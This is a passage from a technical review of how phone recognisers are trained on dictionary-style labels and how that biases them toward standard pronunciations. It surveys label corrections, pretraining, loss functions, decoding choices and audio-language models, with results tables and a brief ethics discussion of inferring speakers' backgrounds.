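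In the ethics statement for their phone recogniser POWSM, Li and colleagues warn that models which replace dialect forms with standard ones may threaten linguistic diversity. They also acknowledge that a model which accurately captures social differences in pronunciation can help someone infer a speaker's demographic group. A call centre, for example, could use a caller's vowels to guess their region or ethnicity and treat them differently.

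Some of this inference is already possible, since the PRiSM tests predicted speakers' first language and location from phone transcripts. But the first-language test used read sentences, and the method worked much less well on conversations. When Bharadwaj and colleagues repeated the test on EdAcc, the collection of Zoom calls, transcripts from dedicated phone recognisers scored between 6.4 and 10.0, compared with 6.3 for guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7 when they gave it the audio and asked directly for the speaker's first language.

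Better phone transcripts are not the main source of the risk that someone with the recording could infer a speaker's background. On the read sentences, the internal activity of Whisper, a word recogniser, revealed the speaker's first language better than that of any phone recogniser, with a score of 84.3 against 74.1 for the best ZIPA model. Faithful transcripts add more risk when an organisation deletes the audio but keeps or shares the text, which may still reveal the speaker's background. None of these tests involved a company using such guesses to make decisions about people, so the harm remains a prediction.

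Scoring programs may need some of the same information to treat dialect speakers fairly. A program can accept [kol] from a speaker of African American English and still correct a learner who drops the d, but only if it can distinguish between them. If the program asked users which variety they speak or want to learn, it would not have to infer this from their voices.

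## Correcting the training transcripts

Training on dictionary-style labels penalises a model for writing [kol] when a speaker drops the d of "cold", but developers can change the labels. Accepting several pronunciations for each word takes the least work. With more effort, developers can use recordings to learn or adjust pronunciations. They can also train software on a small set of human transcriptions and use it to correct a much larger set of G2P labels. Having people transcribe more speech by ear takes the most work.

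### Several pronunciations per word

Developers of older word recognisers often added variants to the pronunciation dictionary. Lehr, Gorman and Shafran (2014), in *Discriminative pronunciation modeling for dialectal speech recognition*, tested this on African American English. They trained their recogniser on 430 hours of broadcast news, and its dictionary averaged 1.1 pronunciations per word. They used about 30 rules to add dialect variants, such as f for the th of "bath" and a dropped final consonant in "hand". The recogniser generated its 100 best transcripts of each recording, and they rescored these with the larger dictionary.

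They also trained a model on 13 hours of transcribed conversation per dialect to adjust these scores. It learned how much to raise or lower a transcript's score for each word, pair of words and dialect sound change in the transcript.

| Method | WER, African American English | WER, standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | 38.2% | 25.2% |
| Dialect variants in the dictionary | 37.7% | 25.3% |
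| Learned adjustments for words | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Learned adjustments for words and sound changes | 36.1% | 24.5% |

The dialect variants alone lowered the error rate by half a point. The best model lowered it by 2.1 points, of which 1.5 came from the words and 0.6 from pronunciation. Little of that 0.6 came from the dialect rules. When Lehr and colleagues replaced the sound changes with plain dictionary phones, the error rate was almost the same, at 36.2%. The gap between the two dialects shrank only from 13.0 to 11.6 points.

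The gains are so small partly because new variants give different words the same pronunciation. The rules give "then" the pronunciation of "den", and "God" that of "got". In the earlier example, adding the variant K OW L helped a recogniser write "cold" when a speaker said [kol] in a sentence about the weather. Now suppose someone says "coal" in a sentence where the language model gives "cold" three times the probability of "coal". As before, the recording fits K OW L 50 times as well as K OW L D.

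| Share of "cold" the dictionary assigns to K OW L | Score for "coal" | Score for "cold" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 3 | coal |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | coal |
| 40% | 50 | 62 | cold |

At a 40% share, the variant that fixed one sentence causes an error in another. At 10%, the recogniser gets both right, though "cold" wins by only 53 to 50 in the weather sentence. The best share depends on how often the speaker drops the d, which varies between people and situations.

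Developers can also be more selective about which variants they add. *A Discriminative Approach to Pronunciation Variation Modeling* (2013), a thesis on recognising names, reports that its methods for automatically selecting variants led to significantly fewer errors with fewer variants per name. But Enarvi and Kurimo (2013) saw only minimal improvement after removing dictionary entries that caused word errors.

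Pronunciation variants can also make training harder. Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, trained two word recognisers on 250 hours from Loquacious, a large collection of English speech. One used a single pronunciation per word, and the other used all the variants in the CMU dictionary. Across four test sets, the recogniser with variants made 16,177 errors and the one without made 15,913. Rossenbach and colleagues suspect that the variants made it harder for the model to learn from scratch by giving it more ways to align each recording with its label.

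At the recognition stage, they also added variants generated by G2P software, with little effect. This was a weak test, because the software supplied pronunciations for only 0.6% of the words in the development set, and only about half of those words received a second pronunciation. None of the variants targeted a dialect.

### Graph CTC

A phone recogniser has to transcribe the pronunciation the speaker used, so it may gain more than a word recogniser from labels that allow several pronunciations. *Graph Connectionist Temporal Classification for Phoneme Recognition* (Grafé and Van hamme, 2025) adapts the CTC loss to accept such labels.

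For each word, their software builds a small graph with one path per pronunciation, then joins the graphs in the order of the words. If "cold" can be [kold] or [kol] and "last" can be [læst] or [læs], the graph for "cold last" has four paths:

[kold læst], [kold læs], [kol læst], [kol læs]

Ordinary CTC adds up the probabilities of all alignments that produce one label. Graph CTC adds them up for every path in the graph G:

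loss = −log Σ P(y | x), summed over all sequences y in G

If each word has two pronunciations, a ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible pronunciation sequences. The graph represents them with only 20 short branches, and a standard algorithm computes the sum over all the sequences without listing them.

This loss no longer penalises [kol], but a model that gives [kol] and [kold] a combined probability of 100% has zero loss on the word, even if it always writes the d. Training also reinforces each form in proportion to the probability it already has, so if a model starts at 90% for [kold] and 10% for [kol], training reinforces [kold] nine times as strongly. The loss therefore relies on the model having learned from other words what a d sounds like.

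Grafé and Van hamme trained their English models on 451 hours of American speech from Common Voice and tested them on TIMIT. They trained their Dutch models on 188 hours of Belgian Dutch. The label columns below show the phone error that would remain if someone always picked the listed pronunciation closest to the human transcription. These label errors and the model scores come from different recordings.

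| Pronunciations allowed per word | English labels | English model, PER | Dutch labels | Dutch model, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Up to 2 | 9.3% | 28.8% | 12.5% | 23.5% |
| Up to 3 | 8.5% | 29.1% | 11.9% | 23.0% |
| All | 8.0% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 23.1% |

Adding a second pronunciation improved the English model considerably. The Dutch model improved slightly with a second pronunciation and again with a third. Further variants made no clear difference, partly because they barely improved the labels. Even if the best pronunciation were always chosen from the full lists, 8% of the English phones and 11.6% of the Dutch phones would be wrong.

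The models' error rates are far above those limits, so most of their errors have other causes. The scores also cover all phones, so it is impossible to tell whether the models improved where speakers depart from the dictionary. The English variants came from G2P software trained on the CMU dictionary, and the Dutch ones from rules for careful, casual and rapid speech. To help dialect speakers, developers would need to add dialect forms to the graph, for example with rules like those of Lehr and colleagues.

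### Choosing and learning pronunciations from audio

Software can choose a pronunciation variant for each recording before training, instead of leaving the choice to the training loss. *Training-Free Pronunciation Transcription via Text-Constrained Acoustic Rescoring* (Asano, Kubo and Kuroki, 2026) describes a method that lists candidate pronunciations for each word and uses an existing phone recogniser to calculate how well each fits the audio. The software works through the sentence from left to right. For each word, it scores the whole sentence with each candidate in turn and keeps the candidate that scores best.

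This works very well in Japanese, where one spelling can have several unrelated readings. The written word for "tomorrow", for example, can be read *asu*, *ashita* or *myōnichi*. On three collections, the character error rate fell from 0.60–1.40% with text alone to 0.04–0.17%. On American conversations from the Buckeye corpus, PFER fell only from 13.76% to 13.21% with two recognisers as judges, and rose to 14.01% with one.

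The differences between English variants are smaller. Asano and colleagues chose between them using PhoneticXEUS and POWSM-CTC, which may favor dictionary pronunciations because both were trained on G2P labels. If a model gives [kold] a higher probability than [kol] even when the speaker dropped the d, it will choose the dictionary form. The English test also had only 200 utterances.

A related approach is to learn new dictionary entries from recordings. Ribeiro, Comini and Lorenzo-Trueba (2023), in *Improving grapheme-to-phoneme conversion by learning pronunciations from speech recordings*, started with only 500 hand-checked words in each of five languages. They trained a G2P model on these words and used it to label 9 to 27 hours of speech. They then trained a phone recogniser on this speech and about 165 hours in other languages, and ran it on the recordings. Another program divided the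 output into words by matching phones to letters. Any pronunciation that the recogniser produced at least k times for the same word went into a new dictionary, which they used to retrain the G2P model.

With k = 1, the G2P model's average PER on unseen words fell from 13.02% to 10.64%. Stricter thresholds removed more mistakes from the dictionary but left fewer words to learn from, and PER was 11.86% with k = 8. In English, 16% of the learned entries were better than the original G2P model's predictions, 9% were worse and 74% were equally good. When the researchers started with more than 2,000 words, the benefit mostly disappeared, and results for Polish and Turkish got slightly worse.

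These results provide little evidence about dialects, because Ribeiro and colleagues measured how closely the G2P model matched pronunciation dictionaries. If the method had learned [kol] for "cold", they would have counted it as an error. The recogniser's language model was also trained on G2P output and favoured familiar sequences of phones. The recordings in each language came from a single studio speaker. The same method could learn dialect forms from recordings of many speakers, but the resulting dictionary entry for "cold" would still not show who had dropped the d in which recording.

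### Adjusting individual features

Some corrections change only certain features of the sounds. MultIPA, the phone recogniser from Taguchi and colleagues, often fails to detect whether a consonant such as p or b is voiced, and does not mark aspiration, the puff of air after the consonant. *Selective Augmentation* (Bystrich, Pritzen and colleagues, 2026) improved MultIPA's training labels using Hindi, which distinguishes all four combinations of voicing and aspiration. G2P software can predict these combinations reliably from Hindi spelling.

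A helper model trained on 7,000 Hindi recordings and a copy of MultIPA each transcribed 7,000 recordings in MultIPA's seven training languages. Where the two models output similar consonants at nearly the same moment, the software combined the Hindi model's voicing and aspiration with the MultIPA copy's place of articulation. For example, if the MultIPA copy output [k] and the Hindi model output an aspirated consonant made in the same place, the new label was [kʰ]. A new model trained on these labels was then tested on German, which neither model had been trained on.

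The test had 240 consonants at the start of recordings, 40 for each of p, t, k, b, d and g. For b, d and g, acoustic measurements showed whether the speaker had voiced the consonant, and the new model got this right 83.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a model trained on the original labels. The new model transcribed 61.2% of p's, t's and k's as aspirated, while the other model never did. Germans do not aspirate all of these consonants, and Bystrich and colleagues could not say what the ideal percentage would be, so the 61.2% does not measure accuracy. The rate was lowest for p, at 25.8%. The revised labels contained just 146 aspirated p's, compared with over 1,000 each for t and k.

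The method takes information from recordings, so it can represent differences between speakers that spelling does not show. But it needs a helper language whose spelling marks the feature. It also only changes features of consonants that both models detect, so it could not remove the d from the label when a speaker pronounces "cold" as [kol].

The rules that mark aspiration in POWSM's English labels do not use the recordings, so they mark it even for second-language speakers who do not aspirate. Li and colleagues suspect that these changes raised POWSM's error rate on English, German and Dutch tests with G2P references. On English audiobooks, its PFER was 2.85%, compared with 1.63% for a ZIPA model trained on the same recordings. The references did not include the corrections, so a model that had learned them would be charged with errors for marking aspiration correctly. No comparison isolates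 the effect of the rules, but any correction to training labels can raise the measured error rate when the test labels still contain the old errors.

### HuPER's corrector

*HuPER* combines a few hours of human transcription with about 100 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech. Its training has four steps:

1. Train an initial phone recogniser on TIMIT, which has human transcriptions.
2. Run this recogniser on LibriSpeech, and use G2P software to generate the dictionary pronunciation of each text.
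3. Train a second model, the corrector, to revise the dictionary pronunciation using the audio.
4. Retrain the recogniser on the corrected labels.

Developers can repeat the last steps with the improved recogniser. If a reader drops the d of "cold", grapheme-to-phoneme (G2P) software still supplies [kold], which the corrector should change to [kol] if the audio supports it. Starting from the dictionary form helps where the initial recogniser makes unrelated errors. But the corrector learns from that recogniser's output, so pronunciations that the recogniser misses may stay uncorrected.

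The paper justifies the approach with a "doubly robust" estimate, a statistical technique for missing data. It treats human labels as data that are missing for most recordings and starts from the machine label everywhere. Where a human label exists, it adds the difference between the two, weighted up to represent similar recordings that nobody checked:

corrected label = machine label + (A / g) · (human label − machine label)

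Here A is 1 if a human label exists and 0 otherwise, and g is the estimated probability that one exists, given the dictionary form and the machine label. Each label is a list with 1 for the chosen phone and 0 for all others.

Suppose that the machine labels include a d in 1,000 recordings of "cold", but the speakers dropped it in 300. People check 100 of the recordings at random and find 30 without a d. Since g is 0.1, each of these corrections counts ten times, so the 30 corrections remove 300 d's and leave the correct total of 700. If the developers wrongly estimated g as 0.2, each would count only five times, leaving 850. But if the machine labels had been right, there would have been nothing to correct and the wrong g would have done no harm. The estimate is doubly robust because, on average, it is right if either the machine labels or the estimated chances are right. The error that remains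 is a product:

remaining error = (g − true g) / g · error of the machine labels

In the example, this is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.2 · 300 = 150.

The proof assumes that the chance of having a human label depends only on the dictionary form and the machine label, and is never zero. This assumption can easily fail when speakers have different dialects. If people mostly check speakers of the standard variety, they will find few missing d's, and the weighting will apply that low rate to everyone. In *HuPER*, the human labels come from TIMIT and the machine labels from LibriSpeech, so whether speech has a human label depends on which collection it comes from. The published training algorithm also has no step that estimates g or applies the weights. The theorem therefore describes an idealised version of the method, and the evidence for the published version is its test results.

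### HuPER's scores, measured by others

In the paper's own tests, HuPER had an average PFER of 8.82% on five English test sets, compared with 15.81% for the next best recogniser. Much of the lead came from Buckeye, where the paper's figures for most of the other recognisers are more than twice those reported by Li and colleagues. Other groups have since tested HuPER. The table gives average error rates. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* uses a slightly different version of PFER, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

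| Source | Test sets | HuPER | Wav2Vec2Phoneme | ZIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HuPER* | Five English sets | 8.8% | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| *HuPER* | The same without Buckeye | 9.2% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Three English sets | 10.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision* | Five English sets | 9.0% | 7.8% | – |

In the measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues, HuPER performs about as well as the other models overall only because of its result on TIMIT, the dataset that supplied its human labels. Its error rate there was 8.3%, compared with 13.1% for ZIPA. On the other two datasets, which contain second-language speech, HuPER averaged 12.1% and ZIPA 9.4%.

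On L2-ARCTIC, HuPER's own paper reports 8.0% for the model and Bharadwaj and colleagues report 12.5%, although both papers give 9.7% for ZIPA and 11.3% for POWSM. Differences in converting HuPER's 42 symbols to IPA could be responsible, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. HuPER also did poorly on languages other than English, averaging 28.2% compared with 17.7% for PhoneticXEUS. This is less surprising, since all of HuPER's labelled training data was English.

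Error rates were also high on other kinds of speech. On an hour of reading by 35 people with progressive aphasia, HuPER had a PFER of 44%, and Wav2Vec2Phoneme had 46%. In *KIRA* (2026), a reading test for children, HuPER's PER on children's speech was 41.66%, which fell to 23.00% after further training on recordings of children. *KIRA* leaves the comparison with expert labels to future work, so it is unclear how much this improvement would help find children's reading mistakes.

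HuPER seems to copy dictionary pronunciations less. In PEDBench, it copied them about half as often as the ZIPA models did, though some of the difference reflects HuPER's lower accuracy. Correcting the labels can therefore reduce bias toward standard pronunciations without lowering the average error rate.

### Replacing G2P labels with human ones

The most direct test of label quality is to train on the same recordings with different labels. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* did this with 41 hours of audio from its eight English collections, using human labels for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data and G2P labels for the rest. The average error, on a length-normalised, feature-weighted measure similar to PFER, was 5.5% with only G2P labels and 3.4% with only human labels. Since the audio was the same, the difference comes from the labels.

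Human labels helped more where transcribers had recorded fine detail. On TIMIT, EpaDB and PSST, ten more hours of them were enough to improve results significantly, by up to 5 percentage points. Speech Ocean and ISLE, whose broader transcriptions are closer to G2P output, needed at least 20 hours.

The researchers also tested whether a large quantity of G2P labels could make up for their lower quality. They trained some models on 5,300 hours of speech with G2P labels before the final training. This helped when there were fewer than 20 to 30 hours of human labels, lowering the error on PSST by up to 4 points. With more human labels, it didn't help significantly and often made results slightly worse. The threshold is approximate because the researchers varied the amount of human-labeled speech in steps of about ten hours.

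The largest improvement over earlier recognisers was on PSST, the recordings of people with aphasia after a stroke, where the lowest error fell from 13.5% to 5.3%. Memorising normal pronunciations helps a recogniser little on such speech. The new model had also been trained on other PSST recordings, from which it learned both what aphasic speech sounds like and how PSST's transcribers write it down.

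ISLE is a harder test because the model had not trained on any of it. The new model's error was about 60% lower than Wav2Vec2Phoneme's on the four collections it had trained on, but only 23% lower on ISLE. Part of its overall lead probably comes from learning each collection's speakers and transcription habits, although ISLE's dictionary-like labels also leave less room for improvement. The final model had learned to transcribe ordinary spelling before it trained on phones, so human labels alone do not explain its scores.

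All the experiments used English. Most languages in IPAPack++ have far fewer than 20 hours of human phonetic labels, so the results suggest that G2P labels are still worth using for them. The threshold could also be different for languages with other sounds or more regular spelling.

### Two hours from one city

A recogniser for a single variety may need less data. In *Automated phonetic transcription for varieties of English*, part of the Wav2IPA project, Partridge, Pater and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser only on Buckeye, the interviews from Columbus, Ohio. They started from XLSR-53, a model pretrained on untranscribed speech in 53 languages, and tested the recogniser on eight Buckeye speakers left out of the training data.

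| Human-labelled training speech | PER on new speakers |
|---|---|
| 73 minutes | 43.8% |
| 147 minutes | 33.8% |
| About 5 hours | About 26% |
| About 14 hours | 25.3% |

Models trained on less than about 40 minutes of data were unusable and repeated the same few symbols. Partridge and colleagues consider the results good from about two hours, though the error fell by another quarter between two and a half hours and five. After they converted the output of all models to a common set of symbols, their best model had a PER of 24.5%. Wav2Vec2Phoneme, trained on thousands of hours of G2P labels, had a PER of 55.3%. Transcribing the words with Whisper and converting them to phones with G2P software gave 52.3%.

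Wav2IPA had the advantage of learning Buckeye's transcription conventions. Its lead over Wav2Vec2Phoneme was smaller on TIMIT, which uses different conventions, with an error rate of 15.9% against 23.9%. Recognisers trained on TIMIT had error rates of about 8%.

The model trained on Buckeye also worked for speakers from outside Ohio. Its PER across TIMIT's eight dialect groups ranged from 14% for the North Midland region, which includes Columbus, to 18% for the South and South Midland. In one test sentence, it left out the r in "dark" for speakers from New England and New York who did not pronounce it, and included an r in "wash" for a Midland speaker who said "warsh". Dictionary labels would have hidden these differences. But the model can output only the symbols it learned from Buckeye, and these have no good match for the vowels an older man from Massachusetts used in "side" and "car".

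### Whose speech the human labels contain

About two thirds of the human-labelled training speech in *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* (26.5 of 41 hours) comes from Buckeye, a corpus of speech from 40 white residents of one city. Most of the rest is read speech from TIMIT, second-language speech and recordings of people with aphasia. None of the eight collections focuses on African American English.

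A model trained on this mixture can still learn some features of dialect speech. People in Columbus also drop t's and d's in casual conversation, so the labels contain real examples of reduced clusters. But speakers of African American English reduce clusters more often and in more contexts, and a feature such as f for th may be rare or absent in the labels. The model's low average error does not show how it handles such features, because all the test sets except ISLE come from the same collections as the training data.

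The Wav2IPA results suggest that a few hours of phonetically transcribed speech per variety could make a large difference. At the rate of TIMIT's transcribers, transcribing two and a half hours of speech would take about seven months. They also marked where each phone starts and ends, which CTC training does not require, so new transcriptions could take less time. For African American English, CORAAL already provides recordings and written transcripts, so only the phonetic transcription is missing.

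Partridge and colleagues plan to save time by having Wav2IPA draft the transcripts for each new variety, which people then correct and use for further training. Transcribers may leave some of the draft's errors in place, as may have happened when L2-ARCTIC's annotators started from dictionary labels. Having someone transcribe part of the new recordings without seeing the draft would show how often this happens.

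## Changing the pretraining, the architecture or the decoding

When human phonetic transcriptions are scarce, developers can keep the G2P labels and change the model's pretraining, how it trains on the labels, or how the software turns its probabilities into a transcript. Developers of word recognisers can also use ordinary transcripts of dialect speech, which are easier to get than phonetic ones.

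### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining uses recordings alone. In HuBERT, a common method, software first sorts short slices of audio into numbered clusters of similar sounds. It then hides some of the slices, and the model predicts their cluster numbers from the rest of the recording. If x̃ is the recording with the slices in set M hidden, and zₜ is the cluster number of slice t, then

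loss = −Σ log P(zₜ | x̃), summed over all t in M

The pretraining targets come from the audio. Suppose 100 people say "It was cold last Sunday", 30 of them drop the d, and the software hides the end of "cold". The loss is lowest for a model that gives the d a probability of 70%, whereas with G2P labels, which follow the dictionary, it is lowest at 100%. Both kinds of training teach a model to use context, but in pretraining it learns from how people speak.

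PRiSM offers some evidence that the resulting models retain details of pronunciation. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the internal activity of WavLM, a self-supervised model, to predict the first language of English speakers, and scored 58.3, higher than with transcripts from any phone recogniser. But the internal activity of ZIPA, which had no self-supervised pretraining, gave a higher score of 73.4.

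Pretraining does not change which outputs minimise the loss on the later G2P labels, so it can help only because real models stop short of that minimum. A pretrained model that already distinguishes [kol] from [kold] may learn the usual sound of each phone before it memorises whole words.

### PhoneticXEUS

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with PhoneticXEUS. They started from XEUS, an encoder pretrained on speech in about 4,000 languages, and trained it on the G2P labels of IPAPack++. For comparison, they trained the same kind of encoder from scratch.

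On the Speech Accent Archive, pretraining lowered the PFER from 11.2% to 8.8%. The PFER fell for 187 of 192 accents, by as much as 6.3 percentage points for Lao speakers. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that pretraining "partially compensates for the canonical bias" of G2P labels, and leave a more principled solution to future work.

The text-only control had a PFER of 10.2% on this archive, so the encoder trained from scratch did worse than the control and PhoneticXEUS did better.

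The gain from pretraining does not seem to depend on one particular model. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared XEUS with MMS, Meta's encoder pretrained on about 1,000 languages, using ordinary CTC and part of the training data. The pretrained encoders had an average PFER between 10.6% and 11.0% on three accented English sets, compared with 12.3% and 12.6% for two encoders trained from scratch.

A model can, however, make fewer errors without being less biased. Even second-language speakers pronounce most phones as in the dictionary, so a model that recognises those phones better will improve on every accent. In PEDBench, PhoneticXEUS output the dictionary's phone at marked departures from the dictionary pronunciation about as often as the ZIPA models did. The pretrained Wav2Vec2Phoneme models did this less often, so pretraining may help in some cases, but these models also differ in their labels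 and architecture. Testing the from-scratch version of PhoneticXEUS on PEDBench would isolate the effect of pretraining.

Pretraining also helped more with some sounds than with others. On words from 95 languages, it more than halved the errors in identifying whether a sound is lateral, like l. Errors in identifying whether a vowel is tense, as in "sheep", or lax, as in "ship", fell by only 14%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the tense-lax distinction depends on cues spread out over time. Many accents differ from dictionary pronunciations in these vowels.

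### Pretraining on ordinary spelling

A model can also be trained to transcribe speech in ordinary spelling before it is trained to transcribe phones. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription*, which found that human labels improve accuracy, also compared phone recognisers trained this way with others built directly on XLSR, a self-supervised model.

The test used ISLE, whose Italian and German speakers were absent from the phone training data. The spelling step lowered the error significantly, whether the final phone labels came from people or from G2P software. It helped at least as much as adding 5,300 hours of speech with G2P labels.

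The paper's explanation is that transcribed speech exposes the model to many speakers and dialects without tying it to standard pronunciations. The spelling "cold" is the right label for both [kol] and [kold], so it does not teach the model that [kol] contains a d.

But learning to spell also teaches a model to recognise words, which it would need to do to write their dictionary pronunciations instead of what the speaker said. ISLE is a poor test for this because its human labels are close to the dictionary, so better word recognition could lower the error without making the model transcribe the accent more accurately. A test on Buckeye or L2-ARCTIC, scored only where speakers departed from the dictionary, would be more informative.

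Other experiments found less benefit from spelling. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the middle layers of XEUS on spelling and the last layer on phones, but the PFER on accented English was 10.5%, the same as without the spelling. Li and colleagues trained POWSM on word and phone recognition together and found no clear evidence that word recognition helped phone recognition. Both experiments mixed the two tasks instead of teaching spelling first, which may explain the smaller benefit.

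### Training on a model's own output

In noisy-student training, an existing model, the teacher, labels recordings that have no transcripts. A student model then trains on these labels, usually alongside the original ones and with distorted audio. Zhu and colleagues used this loss for the 11,851 hours they added to ZIPA's training data:

total loss = loss on G2P labels + 0.5 · loss on the teacher's labels

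The weight of 0.5 reflects how noisy the teacher's labels are.

The method can add many new voices and languages, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and the method can make those mistakes more consistent. Suppose that whenever someone drops the d in "cold", the teacher gives [kold] a probability of 60% and [kol] 40%. If the software keeps only the most probable transcript, the student's label is [kold] every time.

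Zhu and colleagues trained two student models on labels produced by the large CTC model. One student started from the large CTC model and the other from the small one. These are the average distances per recording on L2-ARCTIC before and after this training.

| Model | Distance to dictionary | Distance to what annotators heard |
|---|---|---|
| Large CTC model | 1.87 → 1.75 | 3.69 → 3.67 |
| Small CTC model | 2.54 → 1.94 | 4.60 → 3.79 |

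The large model, which was trained on its own output, hardly improved when scored against what the annotators heard. The small model improved considerably, but only to about the level of its teacher model.

The student models also trained for longer, which accounts for part of the change. When Zhu and colleagues trained the large model for just as long without the new recordings, its average over five test sets, including L2-ARCTIC and Buckeye, was 3.28. The average was 3.20 with the recordings and 3.32 before the extra training.

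The results do not show how much English bias the students inherited. Most of the roughly 4,000 languages in the new recordings were absent from the G2P data, so the teacher could not have memorised their words. Noisy-student training on English dialect speech would be a more direct but riskier test, because the teacher would have learned the standard pronunciation of nearly every word.

### Loss functions and architectures

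Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained XEUS with several losses on the same labels. Intermediate CTC applies the loss to some of the encoder's middle layers as well as the last. Self-conditioned CTC, which PhoneticXEUS uses, also feeds those layers' phone predictions back into the encoder:

h̃ = h + W · p

Here h is a middle layer's activity at one frame, p is the list of phone probabilities calculated from h, and W is a learned matrix. Later layers can then use a first guess at the surrounding phones. The table shows average PFER.

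| Loss | Accented English | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CTC | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| Intermediate CTC | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Self-conditioned CTC | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| CTC plus a decoder | 13.2% | 18.9% |
| The same model, run without its decoder | 10.8% | 21.1% |

The choice of loss affects performance on unseen languages, but on accented English the models perform similarly except for the one with a decoder, which does worse, probably in part because of failures on long recordings. The similar results would make sense if the labels limit performance, since every version learns from the same dictionary pronunciations. Alternatively, some of the losses may reduce the bias, but an average over all phones is too coarse to detect it.

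Adding other languages did not solve the problem either. Bharadwaj and colleagues reasoned that a wider range of sound contrasts might average out the bias from individual languages. They kept about 850,000 English recordings and raised the number in other languages from 150,000 to 600,000. Results improved on unseen languages and did not get worse on English.

### Decoding weights and language labels

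POWSM has both a CTC output and a decoder, and developers can change how much each one counts without retraining the model. In this kind of joint decoding, the software looks for the transcript y with the highest score:

score(y) = w · log P_CTC(y | x) + (1 − w) · log P_decoder(y | x)

Suppose someone says [kol]. The decoder gives [kold] 90% and [kol] 10%, while the CTC output gives them 40% and 60%. With a CTC weight of w = 0.3, [kold] has the higher log score by 1.42, but with w = 0.9, [kol] has the higher score by 0.15. If the CTC output also gives [kold] the higher probability, no weight will produce the right transcript.

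Li and colleagues tried three weights. For the results below, the software kept only the best partial transcript at each step.

| CTC weight | South-England | EpaDB | Tusom | VoxAngeles | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18.21% | 11.88% | 33.52% | 17.58% | 1.66% |
| 0.7 | 18.05% | 11.82% | 24.29% | 17.92% | 1.97% |
| 0.9 | 17.67% | 11.80% | 22.94% | 19.27% | 2.05% |

The gain was about half a point on southern British speech and negligible on Argentinian speakers' English. Li and colleagues suspect that a higher CTC weight limits the decoder's smoothing. The Italian references come from G2P software, so the higher error on Italian could partly reflect model transcripts that are more faithful to the speech.

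The large improvement on Tusom probably has another cause. When the decoder kept three partial transcripts at each step instead of one, the PFER on Tusom was 21.96% even with a CTC weight of 0.3. Widening the search therefore helped at least as much as raising the weight, which suggests that the decoder had been getting stuck on poor partial transcripts.

Raising the CTC weight from 0.3 to 0.7 from the start of training made little difference to English, lowering the error on South-England from 18.59% to 18.50%. Li and colleagues also suggest taking the output from an earlier layer, because other researchers found that Whisper's early layers preserve more phonetic detail. Li and colleagues have not yet tested this on POWSM.

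POWSM also receives a label for the language of each recording. On unseen languages, the label "unknown" worked best:

| Language label | VoxAngeles | Tusom |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 17.11% | 21.96% |
| Chosen by the model | 17.55% | 23.92% |
| English | 19.91% | 24.21% |

When POWSM predicted the language label itself, it classified 68% of the Tusom recordings as English. The label evidently shifts the output towards the sounds and sequences of the language it names. Labelling a dialect speaker's recording "unknown" might therefore produce a more faithful transcript, but Li and colleagues ran this comparison only on unseen languages. The effect on English could be small, since the encoder can recognise English without the label.

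### General audio-language models

Audio-language models are large language models that also accept sound. A user can ask one for a phonetic transcript. They are trained on far more varied material than G2P labels, so they might avoid the bias, but they also encode extensive information about words and standard spelling.

PRiSM included two such models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. They averaged 13.7% and 12.0% PFER on the three English sets, compared with 10.6% for ZIPA. On unseen languages, they averaged 53.8% and 105.4%, mainly because a few transcripts contained very long insertions or repetitions.

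Qwen3-Omni's and Gemini's transcripts did not preserve accents any better than ZIPA's. When phone transcripts were used to predict a speaker's first language, Qwen3-Omni scored 30.5, about the same as ZIPA, and Gemini scored 22.3.

When asked where Hindi speakers came from, both models mostly guessed places in or near New Delhi. They chose the right location for only 5.3% and 6.5% of recordings, compared with 3.3% for always naming the most common one. A small network trained on their phone transcripts got about a third right, so the transcripts contained regional differences that the models did not use when answering the question directly.

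When Gemini reasoned before answering, its score for naming the speaker's first language on the Zoom calls in EdAcc fell from 32.7 to 24.9. It often mistook Slavic and South Asian accents for those of Romance languages such as Spanish, and "syllable-timed rhythm" appeared in its reasoning for 65% of these errors.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer Google model, still did slightly better on Levantine Arabic when it wrote the words first, and Sapirstein and colleagues found the same for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. GPT-Audio's character error rate was 23.3% when Gemini converted its written words to sounds and 24.9% when GPT-Audio transcribed the sounds directly. Its direct transcripts were also worse for rural Palestinian speakers (28.6%) than for Lebanese speakers (23.2%), while Gemini's error rates for these two groups were almost equal, at 21.0% and 20.8%.

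*PEDBench* tests the still newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on a set of acted recordings. Gemini got 89.9% of phones right, compared with 87.0% for a Wav2Vec2Phoneme model and 96.7% for a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further training that included TIMIT's human transcriptions. Audio-language models can therefore become good phone recognisers, but the Qwen2.5-Omni result, too, may be due more to the labels than to the type of model.

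Larger and newer models still have trouble recognising words in many accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including several audio-language models. For each of eight datasets, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. On one of those, L2-ARCTIC, even the model that did best on Vietnamese speakers' English had a gap of 10 points.

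A newer recogniser did much worse than an older one on some accents, by up to 65 points. Metzger and colleagues point out that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took accents into account. A developer would quickly notice a new model getting worse at mainstream American English, but could easily miss the same problem with another accent.

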